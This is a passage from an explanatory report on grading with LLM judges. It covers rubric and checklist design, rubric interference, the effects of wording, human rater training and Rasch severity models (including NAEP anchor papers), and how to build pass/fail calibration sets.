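| Recommends consulting a professional about the dose | +4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Explains in overly technical terms | −2 |

For each criterion, a judge receives the conversation, the answer and that criterion alone, and decides whether the answer meets it. A program then computes

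score = (points of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

An answer that does everything right scores 22/22. One that ignores the needles and invents a clinical fact scores (5 + 7 + 4 − 8)/22, or 36%. The points reflect the physicians' judgement of how much each item matters.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results. It applied 41,180 criteria, about 30% of which described things an answer should avoid. Eighty-five percent of the criteria were specific to one conversation. The other 15% came from a set of 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across conversations and which several physicians had endorsed. OpenAI tested its judge on these 34.

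The test used a measure called macro-F1. For the verdict "met", precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physicians shared, and recall is the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge reproduced. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 score for "met" with the F1 score for "not met". Physicians gave the verdict "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always returned "met" would agree with them that often but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, close to the level at which physicians match one another, so it can stand in for another physician when applying these criteria. But its agreement with physicians who apply the same criteria doesn't show whether those criteria describe a good medical answer.

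### One rubric or many small criteria

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, compared ways of presenting criteria to a judge. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five methods:

- **Single rubric:** the judge receives the experts' own rubric and grades the answer in one call.
- **List of items:** the judge checks each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
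- **Decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program tunes their weights on artificial examples.
- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric in more detail, adding rules, examples and an expert role for the judge.
- **DSPy:** a program of that name searches for the instructions that give the smallest error on artificial examples.

The texts came from four sets that experts had already scored. PERSUADE supplied 235 school essays, scored from 1 to 6. HarmBench supplied 596 model responses to harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3 by how many of three people thought the model had complied. BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialist biology questions, each with its own list of up to 22 items. TwistDNA has 70 records of models trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, scored from 0 to 6. Error was the average distance from the experts' score as a fraction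 of the scale's range, so an error of 0.12 on the essays is 0.6 of a point.

Five models served as judges: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a smaller version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Averaging their results gives these errors, where lower is better:

| | Single rubric | List of items | Decomposition | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 0.129 | – | 0.156 | 0.135 | 0.258 |
| HarmBench | 0.119 | – | 0.257 | 0.454 | 0.205 |
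| BioTAQ | 0.168 | 0.146 | – | 0.182 | 0.215 |
| TwistDNA | 0.058 | 0.092 | – | 0.117 | 0.190 |

The single rubric did best on three of the four sets, and Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. Their headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single rubric on these five models with the single rubric on weaker models. It therefore mostly reflects the benefit of a better judge and does not measure the rubric's advantage over the other methods.

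BioTAQ is the exception. Checking items separately helped the two smaller GPT models a little and Claude 3.5 Haiku a lot (its error fell from 0.263 to 0.155), while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did better with all the items in one call. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. More importantly, the "single rubric" for BioTAQ was already a list of small items written by biologists, so the comparison is between one call and many, using the same criteria.

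Decomposition was the only method that replaced descriptions of levels with smaller criteria, and a model wrote those criteria. The RAND results are therefore good evidence against letting software elaborate a rubric that experts have written, but they provide little evidence about small criteria that experts write themselves. Some of the poor results may also come from faulty prompts. On TwistDNA, four of the five models had exactly the same error with DSPy, 0.188, which would be unlikely if their scores depended closely on the content of the records.

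*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a set of 284 programming tasks from the company Scale AI, uses small criteria written by experts. Each task has a checklist, with 10 to 17 items on average. The judge grades each item in a separate call, answering YES or NO, and is told not to make its own judgement of quality. One item, for example, is whether the programmer moved a piece of code into a shared package.

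When Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers five times, it gave the same verdict all five times on 506 of 510 items (99.2%). Agreement among three judges from different providers had a kappa of 0.74 to 0.84 on 1,306 items. Between judges and people, kappa was 0.78 to 0.88 on a sample of 200. These kappas are far higher than those physicians or judges reach on most open-ended work.

Several features of SWE Atlas besides the size of the criteria could explain this. Three experts had reviewed every criterion, and the team dropped those that at least two of them called invalid, too prescriptive or ambiguous. The judge's instructions also included sample verdicts. Many of the criteria concern facts, and criteria of that kind are close to a reference answer. For example, one task is to explain why an email program sometimes sends replies to the wrong user, and a good answer has to show, among other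 things, that two contacts can share one reply address.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, a 2026 study, had cheap and expensive judges grade exam answers using a rubric that a model had extracted from each exam. The choice of judge and its settings accounted for 0.2% of the variation in scores. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer it contained, and there is no official answer for a travel article or a reply to a complaint.

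The RAND and SWE Atlas results are compatible, partly because they measure different things. RAND measured distance from experts' scores and ran each method once, while SWE Atlas mainly shows that verdicts repeat. The SWE Atlas agreement figures apply to single items, but an answer passes only if it meets every mandatory item. If two judges agree on 95% of items and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on every item on a ten-item list only about 60% of the time.

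### Criteria that affect one another

Grading all the criteria in one prompt takes fewer calls than grading each one separately, but the verdict on one criterion can then depend on which others are in the list. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this effect rubric interference. In the study, four open models graded answers against HealthBench criteria, first one at a time and then up to ten together. For the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the two verdicts on a criterion matched 89% of the time, but all the verdicts on an answer matched in only 36% of cases. Random variation between runs can't explain this, since each model's verdicts matched at least 98% of the time when it repeated the same grading.

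The effect grew with the number of criteria. On scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, the average gap between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Reordering the criteria also changed scores, as did adding criteria from other conversations. In one case, Qwen3-14B gave an answer about business ethics 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it graded them separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factual support when it graded them together.

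Separate grading makes verdicts more stable, but the study doesn't show that it makes them more accurate. Measured against GPT-4.1's verdicts on HealthBench, the two smallest models did better grading the criteria together (77% versus 73% for Qwen3-8B), and the two larger ones did slightly better grading them separately. Related criteria may give a weak judge useful context. That would fit the RAND finding that one call can be as accurate as many, although in RAND's case the larger models benefited from using one call. The study did not test leading commercial models for interference.

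The researchers also trained the models to give the same verdicts when grading a whole list of criteria as when grading each criterion separately. This raised the share of scientific answers with fully matching scores from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B, but had no effect for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. Someone who rents a judge can't retrain it, so they must either pay for separate calls or keep the list and its order fixed.

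### How wording changes verdicts

A criterion can also produce different verdicts when its meaning stays the same and only its presentation changes. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels but kept their descriptions, so the description of the best answer was paired with the lowest number. A judge that relied on the descriptions would pick the same ones as before. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the study compared each judge's agreement with itself after the reversal with its agreement over two identical runs. Agreement was never higher after the reversal, which affected every judge to some extent.

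Paraphrasing has a similar effect. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini with the same essay rubric in its original form, in reverse order and in different words. Scores shifted most under methods that put the raw rubric text into the prompt, and less when the researchers first converted the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and adjusted the scores afterwards.

Descriptions of levels also leave room for interpretation, even when they sound absolute. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the top level for factual accuracy required an answer to be "entirely accurate". People gave that level to 50 of 120 answers, while one model judge gave it to 70 of 117 and another seldom used it. The word "entirely" didn't prevent this disagreement, but the study didn't test other wordings, so it can't show that the word caused it.

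Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, make a broader claim about wording, on weaker evidence. They trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, without the answer, and it did better than chance on HealthBench and on a set of research questions. They take this as a sign that wording biases verdicts toward pass or fail. But even a perfect judge would produce this pattern, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, if small models rarely mention drug interactions, a classifier can learn that their answers usually fail criteria that require it.

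The second test reversed the meaning of 1,000 criteria and left the answers unchanged. The judge, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict in only 17% of cases for one set of answers and 32% for another. Most of the time it judged both the original and the reversed criterion "not met". This can be correct, because an answer that doesn't mention insulin meets neither "recommends insulin" nor "advises against insulin".

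A third test leaves less room for other explanations. In each of 493 pairs, the judge was given one answer written to meet a criterion and another written to break it. It got both right in 38% of pairs and both wrong in 18%, where guessing would give 25% for each. A small judge may therefore barely apply a criterion. Bagaria and colleagues say they do not establish causality, and the experiments with renumbering and paraphrasing are better evidence that presentation alone changes scores.

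Short criteria leave room for interpretation, but lengthening them can make a judge agree less with people. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had nine people and three judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) check reports by three AI research tools against 2,593 criteria that experts had written for 101 research questions. When a model rewrote each criterion, adding qualifiers and examples, macro-F1 between judge and people fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, close to what guessing would give.

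Sharma and colleagues suggest that the rewriting shifted the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If so, the judge may have applied the new text well and still disagreed with people who had graded by the old one. Either way, the grades no longer followed the experts' standard. Adding a few short examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant policy, had the opposite effect and raised macro-F1 by 1 to 4 points. These examples showed what a criterion covers, but they were not graded answers.

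The judges also agreed less with people when they could answer "partially satisfied" (0.53–0.57). Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity. Some of the drop comes from having three possible verdicts, but a middle option also creates a second boundary where graders can disagree.

### What criteria leave open

A checklist can settle two of the four things that "good quality" leaves to the grader, namely which attributes count and how much weight each carries. The list may still contain the wrong attributes, and people often discover this only when they test it on examples, as the participants in Shankar and colleagues' study did.

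Written criteria only partly settle the other two, the meaning of the words and the pass line. Even with a threshold of 80% of the points, a grader has to decide what counts as passing each criterion.

Graders can still disagree widely when they share written criteria. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians applied the same criteria to the same answers. Their kappa was 0.51, and their scores for a whole answer differed by 0.235 on average, where full marks are 1. Every candidate judge was also stricter than the labels the physicians settled on, so the written criteria had not removed differences in severity either.

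Better wording can't do much to reduce this disagreement, at least in the original HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between the 34 consensus criteria explained only 4 to 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Physicians disagreed slightly more often on criteria that called for a value judgement than on factual ones, and no less often on longer criteria. The wording and the length of the answer together explained about 1% of the variation. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular answer. Physicians had already reviewed these criteria, though, so worse ones might well have a larger effect.

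In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, the answers on which two groups of physicians disagreed most were often broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when a symptom becomes an emergency or what follow-up the patient needs. Physicians differ on whether to give credit for a point that an answer only implies.

The kettle reply has the same problem. One grader may accept "within two working days of approving the photo" as a delivery date because the customer can roughly work out the day, while another may say it gives no date. The shop can settle this case by ruling that an estimate counts, but a reply with "probably before the weekend" will divide the graders again. A model could keep rewriting the criterion until all the judges agreed, but *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that rewriting contested criteria this way increased judges' agreement with one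 another but not with people.

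## What have reference examples done for human graders?

Two teachers can read the same description of a level-4 essay and picture different essays. For decades, examination boards have therefore shown graders sample scripts that are already scored, so reference examples have a much longer record with people than with models.

### How a large examination uses sample scripts

The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of school students in reading, writing, mathematics and other subjects. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) runs the assessment and publishes its scoring procedures in detail. NCES reports that 183 scorers graded about 105,000 responses for the 2011 writing test.

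To prepare, staff start with 200 student responses to each question and choose the sample scripts, which NAEP calls anchor papers, and further sets for practice and testing. A standing committee of educators, subject experts and curriculum specialists reviews their selection and, according to NCES, uses the scripts to refine the written scoring guide. Reading real responses can change the criteria before scoring begins, much as it did for the participants in Shankar and colleagues' study.

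Scorers work in teams of 10 to 12 and learn one question at a time. According to NCES's *Training Packets* (2008), the trainer reads out the question and the description of each score, then goes through the anchor papers with the team. Notes on each training paper explain its score. These notes are especially important for writing questions, which all share one general six-point guide. The guide describes a 4 in general terms, and the anchor papers show what a 4 looks like for a particular question.

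Next, each scorer independently grades a practice set of 10 to 12 papers. The trainer counts how many people gave each score, may ask someone to defend their score, and then announces the correct one. According to NCES, the papers in the first practice set are usually more straightforward than those in the second.

For longer questions, scorers must then pass a test. NCES's *Qualifying Sets* (2008) specifies two sets of 10 to 12 papers that cover the whole range of scores. In some subjects, the sets include strong and weak examples of the same score, such as a high 2 and a low 2. A scorer must match the official score exactly on 90% of papers when the scale has two points, 80% when it has three, and 70% when it has four to six. If a scorer fails, the trainer can give them more training, let them score on probation, or ask for their removal.

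With only 20 papers, the test can pass or fail the wrong scorers. A scorer who would match the official score on 60% of papers in the long run has about a 25% chance of reaching the required 14 matches, while one who would match 80% has about a 9% chance of failing.

Repeating the qualifying test with the same papers weakens it further, because a candidate who remembers the official scores can pass without having learned the standard. The Florida Department of Education's *Report on the Scoring of the FCAT Writing Assessment* describes two scoring sites that invited back candidates who had narrowly failed and gave them largely the same training and qualifying papers as before. The report advises reconsidering this practice.

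NAEP keeps checking scorers after they qualify. Supervisors reread about 5% of each person's work, and a second scorer grades 5% of responses in large assessments and 25% in small ones. According to NCES's *Calibration of Scoring Raters* (2007), a team also generally grades the same five to ten previously scored responses after any break of more than 15 minutes. To check whether the standard has changed between years, current scorers regrade responses from an earlier assessment without conferring with the people who first scored them.

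### The agreement that NAEP achieves

Even after all this, two NAEP scorers often give the same essay different scores. In the 2007 writing test, NCES found that exact agreement ranged from 51% to 75% across questions, and 19 of the 40 questions fell below 60%. In 2011, none of the 44 questions reached 70%. NCES considers 60% acceptable for a complex writing question on a six-point scale, but expects close to 100% for a simple two-point mathematics question.

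These lower figures are not directly comparable with the 70% that scorers need to qualify, because the qualifying test compares a scorer with the official score, while the later check compares two scorers, either of whom may be wrong. For example, two scorers might each match the official score on 75% of papers and otherwise miss by one point, equally often up and down. If their errors are independent, they will match each other on only 59% of papers (0.75 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.125 × 0.125).

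Agreement also depends on whether graders talk to each other. In 2002, pairs or groups of NAEP scorers often discussed difficult responses before scoring them, but since 2007 everyone has scored writing alone. NCES's *Writing Interrater Agreement* gives this as the main reason the 2002 and 2007 statistics differ significantly. A score that several people agree on together doesn't show whether each would have given it alone.

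NAEP's records show how well trained scorers agree, but not how much of that agreement comes from the sample scripts, because every scorer also receives the written guide and feedback. Estimating the effect of training requires experiments that can distinguish a strict grader from one who happened to receive weak work.

### Separating severity from quality

The many-facet Rasch model makes this distinction. It treats a score as the result of several influences, called facets, and estimates each one separately. In an essay examination, as *The Analysis of Rater Effects* sets out, following the work of John Linacre, the facets are the student, the task and the rater. For a scale with several levels, the model is

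ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − step(k)

Here P(k) is the probability that the grader gives score k, ln is the natural logarithm, and step(k) is how hard it is to move from score k − 1 to score k. With only pass and fail there is one step, which can be absorbed into the difficulty:

ln(P(pass) / P(fail)) = quality − difficulty − severity

Suppose the task's difficulty is 0. A lenient grader has a severity of −1 and a severe one has a severity of +1. The model then gives these chances of a pass:

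| | Lenient grader | Severe grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Essay of quality 0** | 73% | 27% |
| **Essay of quality 2** | 95% | 73% |

The weaker essay is as likely to pass with the lenient grader as the stronger essay is with the severe one. Their raw pass rates would be equal, but the model adjusts for who graded them.

Nobody knows the quality of the essays beforehand, so it may seem impossible to estimate severity. But when two graders mark the same essays, quality cancels out. For any one essay,

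P(A passes, B fails) / P(A fails, B passes) = e^(severity of B − severity of A)

Comparing the graders therefore requires only the essays on which they disagree. If A passes 30 essays that B fails, and B passes 10 that A fails, the ratio is 3, so B is more severe by ln 3, or about 1.1 units.

This also distinguishes the two earlier pairs of judges, who had the same kappa of 0.4. For the pair with 15 disagreements in each direction, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so neither judge is more severe. In the other pair, all 30 disagreements went the same way. Judge B is clearly more severe, but the ratio has no finite value because the model requires at least an occasional disagreement in the other direction.

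Once the model has estimated the severities, it can also check each grader's consistency by comparing actual verdicts with expected ones. For a verdict x, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with an expected pass probability P, the surprise is

(x − P)² / (P × (1 − P))

If an essay has a 90% chance of passing, a pass contributes 0.11 and a fail contributes 9. A grader's average across essays should be close to 1. A grader with a much higher average often passes work that the model predicts they will fail, or fails work that it predicts they will pass, and adjusting for severity won't fix that.

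The method needs graders whose work overlaps. If one grader marks only one school's essays and another marks only a second school's, a low pass rate could mean a severe grader or weak essays. Having every grader score a common set of essays solves this. The model also measures severity only relative to other graders or to a fixed reference, so comparing graders with one another will not reveal that all of them are too lenient.

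A single severity figure also assumes that a grader is equally strict with everyone. *Using Multifacet Rasch Analysis to Examine the Effectiveness of Rater Training* tested this assumption on trainees who rated crews' performance, and found several whose ratings were inconsistent for particular crews. A trainer can discuss those cases with the trainee, which would be hard with only an average. Researchers also fit the Rasch model to grades given by language models.

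### What training changes

*Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998) applied this model to essays from an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles. Before and after training, sixteen raters, half of them experienced, scored overlapping selections from 60 essays separately for content, rhetorical control and language. Training improved the raters' understanding of the criteria and made them more consistent with themselves, but they still differed in severity. Because the study compared the same people before and after, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

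Other work suggests that severity is hard to change. Eckes, a researcher on language testing, cites several studies in which raters still differed in severity after training, and one in which groups of raters differed over three years. A lasting difference is predictable, so an examination board can correct for it statistically even if training does not remove it. Inconsistency is harder to correct because a rater may be too harsh on one essay and too lenient on the next.

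Graders may still differ in severity after studying sample scripts because the samples show points on a scale and not the boundaries between them. Two graders can study the same typical 3 and typical 4 and still disagree about an essay that falls between them. Examples close to a boundary, such as NAEP's high 2s and low 2s, leave less room for disagreement.

Psychologists have studied a similar method, frame-of-reference training, mostly with people who rate employees' work. Trainers explain what good and poor performance look like on each dimension, and trainees rate sample performances and get feedback. Researchers then measure accuracy, usually as the distance between a trainee's ratings and experts' scores. This tests more than whether raters agree with each other, but it depends on the experts being right.

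*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) combined the results of earlier experiments on frame-of-reference training and three other methods, including training that warns raters about common errors. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) did the same with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. *Understanding Frame-of-Reference Training* (Woehr, 1994), one of the individual experiments, involved 174 people and also found that ratings were more accurate after training.

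It is less clear which part of the training helps. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, argued that earlier experiments had used weak control groups, which made it too easy to show a benefit. They tested the components separately against a stricter control. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. Teaching the standard itself made raters agree more with one another but did not add to their accuracy.

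If that result holds generally, explaining a standard can make graders agree more with each other without making their scores more accurate. The result also suggests that giving graders scored examples to study might help less than having them grade the examples before seeing the scores. NAEP uses both methods: scorers study anchor papers, and they also grade practice papers before hearing the official scores.

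### Calibrating graders across universities

In universities, there is often no official score to learn, so graders must first agree on one, and their initial judgments differ widely. *Achievement Matters* (Hancock, Freeman and colleagues, 2015) cites a British study in which six experienced examiners in each of four disciplines ranked five pieces of student work. Nine of the 20 pieces were ranked best by one examiner and worst by another.

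Hancock and colleagues ran a project to calibrate accounting academics in Australia, testing whether they could learn to apply five existing national standards for accounting graduates in the same way. The standards covered knowledge, application skills, judgement, communication and teamwork, and self-management. The project grew to 35 reviewers from 17 institutions.

Before each workshop, reviewers graded three pieces of student work online and wrote reasons for their verdicts. They could see one another's reasons but not who had written them. In the workshop, groups of four or five discussed the first piece until they agreed, then settled any differences between groups. They repeated this with the other pieces, then with new ones to check that the agreement carried over. The recommended version of the method includes at least one piece that clearly meets the standard, one that clearly doesn't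 and one that is borderline.

In one comparison, the standard deviation of reviewers' marks for the same student work fell by 50% after the workshop. A control group that did not attend showed no significant change. *Does calibration reduce variability in the assessment of accounting learning outcomes?* (O'Connell, De Lange and colleagues, 2016), from the same project, also reports that the workshops reduced variation between graders on application skills and judgement.

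The control group makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. But if the reviewers had discussed those pieces in the workshop, they may partly have been repeating verdicts they had agreed on there. Grading new work would better test whether they had learned a standard. The smaller standard deviation also doesn't show whether reviewers came to agree more on how strictly to grade or on which work was better.

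O'Connell and colleagues found that the workshops also made graders more confident. *Social moderation, assessment and assuring standards for accounting graduates* (Watty, Freeman and colleagues, 2014) reports from interviews and comments that participants felt they had developed a shared understanding. Neither finding shows that the graders' verdicts were more accurate.

Reviewers quickly agreed on the standard for knowledge, but needed three workshops on written communication before grading of live student work began. The assignments were part of the difficulty. If a task gave students no chance to show that they could write for a client, reviewers couldn't judge that skill, even if they agreed on what good writing was. Reviewers therefore learned to check the assignment before grading the answers, and many later rewrote their own assignments.

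The effect of a workshop also seems to fade. At first, reviewers graded live student work at their own universities a month or more after the workshop. Hancock and colleagues became concerned that the reviewers' standards were slipping, and the team later found evidence of this. From the third round, they moved live grading to the day after the workshop. NAEP uses refresher sets to guard against a similar problem over hours instead of weeks, though their use alone does not show how fast scorers drift.

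### Sadler's case for examples with explanations

Royce Sadler, an Australian education researcher, gave the best-known theoretical account of why graders need examples. Sadler developed it in the 1980s, while Queensland was reforming how its schools assessed their own students. Discussion papers from that period, collected in the Board of Secondary School Studies' *Review of school-based assessment (ROSBA)*, include a case for stating standards explicitly. The question was how to state them so that teachers in different schools would apply the same standards.

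Sadler argued in *Specifying and Promulgating Achievement Standards* (1987) that descriptions alone cannot give graders a shared standard. Readers interpret a phrase such as "good control of language" by comparison with work they already know, so a teacher used to strong students will expect more than one used to weak students.

An example fixes the level more firmly, because everyone can look at the same piece of work. But most features of an example have nothing to do with its grade. Suppose the online shop shows its graders three passing replies to complaints that all happen to open with an apology. A grader could conclude that every passing reply must apologise, when the shop passed them for giving correct instructions. The examples therefore need an explanation of which features determined the verdict. Several examples of the same level also help, because good work can reach that level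 in different ways.

Sadler therefore recommended combining examples with descriptions, so that each makes up for what the other lacks. In *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (1989), he notes that his theory matters where a judgement draws on several criteria, and much less where an answer is simply right or wrong.

Hendry, Armstrong and Bromberger, in *Implementing standards-based assessment effectively*, cite evidence that many students struggle to understand written standards until they work with examples, and that marking and discussing examples in class raises their achievement. This supports part of the argument for reference examples, because students learning what teachers want are in a similar position to new graders, though they don't have to score hundreds of essays consistently.

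Critics object that standards learned through examples and discussion can remain known only to a small group, so students and new graders can't consult them. *You can see the quality in front of your eyes* quotes John Brennan's view that the "shared understandings of an academic elite" cannot support standards in a mass university system. This objection is strong against unwritten standards but weaker against Sadler's proposal, since a board can publish annotated examples for everyone.

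A second objection concerns how groups reach agreement. *Social moderation and calibration versus codification*, a review of work on calibration in universities, points out that graders differ in expertise and power. A junior lecturer may give way to a professor whose reasons are no better, and the group will then record the professor's standard as a consensus. The accounting project reduced this risk by collecting anonymous verdicts first, but its reviewers still had to defend them face to face. The review also finds little research on how well calibration works, and stresses that graders have difficulty sharing standards they cannot fully put into words.

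## How is a set of passing and failing examples built, used and checked?

A calibration set for a model judge serves much the same purpose as the anchor, practice and qualifying papers that NAEP gives its scorers. Each item has an output, a pass or fail verdict, and usually a person's reason for the verdict. Most published advice on building such a set comes from engineers who have done it for companies, not from experiments. The numbers they recommend are rules of thumb, and some look too small once you calculate the margins of error.

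### Choosing the people and the outputs

A judge that matches someone's labels applies that person's standard, so choosing the labeller largely determines what "good" means. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* argues that the people closest to a product's requirements and users, such as product managers and salespeople, should define success. In the shop with the cracked kettle, that would be whoever runs customer service.

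Practitioners disagree about how many experts to use. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide based on work with more than 30 companies, Husain starts by finding one principal expert. Willison (2024), summarising the guide, explains that one person keeps the scores consistent. Google's Chrome team prefers three or more in *Build an expert judge* (Chrome for Developers), because a single expert passes on personal biases and two can't break a tie.

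The shop could give one expert the final say and have a second person label part of the set independently, since it takes another grader to find out where the expert's policy is unclear. For an expert working alone, the Chrome team suggests relabeling a random 10% of the items a week later. In a set of 50, that is five items, which would reveal only gross inconsistency.

The outputs should come from real use where possible. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend reading at least 100 records of user sessions, chosen to cover different users and tasks, and continuing until new records show no new kinds of failure. They advise labelling the first 30 without a model's help, since its early suggestions can bias the reader. This also gives the reader's criteria time to change before anyone writes them into the judge's instructions.

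Failures are needed to teach and test a judge, but a decent product produces few of them. In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, Yan recommends having 50 to 100 failures in a set of more than 200 examples. Yan gets extra failures by running the task on smaller, weaker models, whose mistakes resemble those that occur in production. In Yan's experience, asking a strong model to insert faults works less well because the faults are too exaggerated or too subtle.

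Yan also runs a reasonably precise judge over unlabelled outputs and sends the likely failures to people. This saves a lot of reading, but it finds only the failures the judge can already detect. Someone still has to label a random sample of the outputs the judge passed.

### Labelling and settling disputes

Each expert should label the examples alone, marking each one pass or fail and writing down why. Yan prefers two verdicts to a five-point scale because people struggle to tell a 3 from a 4 even with a detailed rubric. Managers sometimes ask for a scale so that they can move the threshold later, but Yan has never seen one do so. The written reasons should be detailed enough for a new employee to understand, according to Willison's summary.

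To save time, the Chrome team suggests having a model draft the labels and reasons and having experts correct them. This is risky for held-out labels, because an expert who starts from a model's verdict may accept it in doubtful cases. If a similar model later serves as the judge, its agreement with the "human" labels will then overstate how well it matches the experts' independent judgment.

When the experts disagree, the Chrome team has them group the disputed items, read one another's reasons and revise the rubric until kappa reaches 0.61. A majority vote then settles each label. But on 30 items split evenly between passes and failures, a kappa of 0.61 means agreement on about 24, and the 95% interval is roughly 0.33 to 0.89. The shop will learn more about whether its rubric is clear from the written reasons than from the exact kappa.

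Sometimes the task or an automatic check is at fault. Anthropic's engineers want tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. They report that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found, among other problems, that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs to the benchmark and a switch to less restrictive software around the model, the score was 95%.

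Some disputes will remain after all this because both verdicts are reasonable, and a majority vote would only hide them. The shop can either make a rule for such cases or report the judge's agreement separately for unanimous and divided items.

When the rubric changes, someone has to recheck the earlier labels, because they may no longer follow it. The items that prompted the change can no longer be held out for the final test, because the judge's instructions now include a rule written to decide them.

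### Cases on both sides of the pass line

A judge's example set needs borderline cases for the same reason that NAEP uses high 2s and low 2s. The most informative items are pairs of nearly identical examples with different verdicts. For the kettle, the shop might pass "We usually send replacements within two working days of approving the photo" and fail "Your replacement should be with you soon", because only the first lets the customer work out a likely day.

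Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests a set of 30 to 50 items, for instance 10 passes and 20 failures, including both obvious and subtle failures. Its example is an application that writes mottos and picks colours for companies. A dental practice asks for a "clean, professional, bright" design and gets yellow as its main colour. Yellow is bright, but the labeller fails it because it suggests stained teeth.

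However, the suggested passes are all easy to grade, so every difficult item is a failure. Someone tuning the judge on this set could make it far too strict, and it would still grade every item correctly. The set needs replies that barely pass as well as replies that barely fail.

One way to find difficult items is to run two judges and see where they disagree. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, used Claude Sonnet 5 to regrade 3,000 answers that a DeepSeek model had graded. The judges disagreed on 252. One of the study's researchers labelled these and 252 answers the judges agreed on, without seeing either verdict.

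DeepSeek matched the person in about three fifths of the disputed cases and, judging by the published totals, in about 94% of the others. Pooling the 504 labels would give an agreement of roughly three quarters, which is far too low because half of the labelled answers are disputed, compared with only 8.4% of all answers. Weighting each group by its share of all answers gives 91.4%.

By the same figures, a researcher who labelled only the answers on which the judges disagreed would have missed most of DeepSeek's errors. DeepSeek differed from the person on about 8.6 of every 100 answers, and Claude made the same mistake on about 5 of those.

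### Dividing the set

Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure, divided into three parts:

- **Examples to show** (10–20%) may appear in the judge's instructions.
- **Examples to tune on** (40–45%) stay out of the instructions. The developer runs the judge on them repeatedly, reads its mistakes and revises the instructions.
- **Held-out labels** (40–45%) stay unused until the end, when the developer runs the judge on them once.

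They would like 30 to 50 passes and as many failures in each of the two larger parts. A set of 100 is too small for that, since the held-out part would have at most 45 items. Even 30 of each takes at least 133 labels in total. A panel needs more, because combining several judges takes labels too. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats labels as a fixed budget, in which each added judge uses up some of the labels available for fitting and checking the combination.

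Advice conflicts on which examples to show the judge. SkillsMP's *Validate Evaluator*, a copy of Husain's instructions for testing a judge, allows only clear-cut cases in the prompt. Splunk's *How to Set Up Evals with LLM-as-Judge* recommends including disputed ones: "If your team argued about it, the judge needs it." Neither cites evidence, and experiments are needed to show whether examples in the prompt improve verdicts at all. Sadler's argument supports using difficult cases with reasons attached, provided that the experts have settled them.

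### Showing, testing and correcting

People use the word "calibration" for three different jobs, and a set of labels that suits one can spoil another.

| Job | Labels it needs | How to choose them |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the judge the standard | A few, with reasons | By hand |
| Testing whether the judge is fit for use | Many good and many bad outputs, none used in building the judge | Separately for good and bad, with difficult cases included |
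| Correcting a pass rate afterwards | Outputs typical of those the judge is grading, none used in building the judge | At random |

Showing the judge examples is meant to change its verdicts. Testing checks whether the verdicts are good enough without changing them. Correcting also leaves the verdicts unchanged, but adjusts the total for errors the judge is known to make.

Gharat and Komiyama (2026), in *SGHA*, used calibration examples only to test their judges. Their system reads scientific papers and proposes research problems, which five judges from different providers scored on ten criteria. Before the real scoring, each judge graded a set of examples that included vague ideas, overly broad ones and well-sourced, formally stated problems. The researchers checked whether each judge applied the rubric in the intended direction. They didn't adjust any judge's prompt in response, and all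 five kept the same rubric.

This approach leaves real differences between the judges visible, whereas tuning each prompt separately could hide them. But contrasting examples like these can only identify a judge that scores vague proposals above precise ones. Detecting that one judge is a point more lenient than another requires examples close in quality and labels precise enough to separate them.

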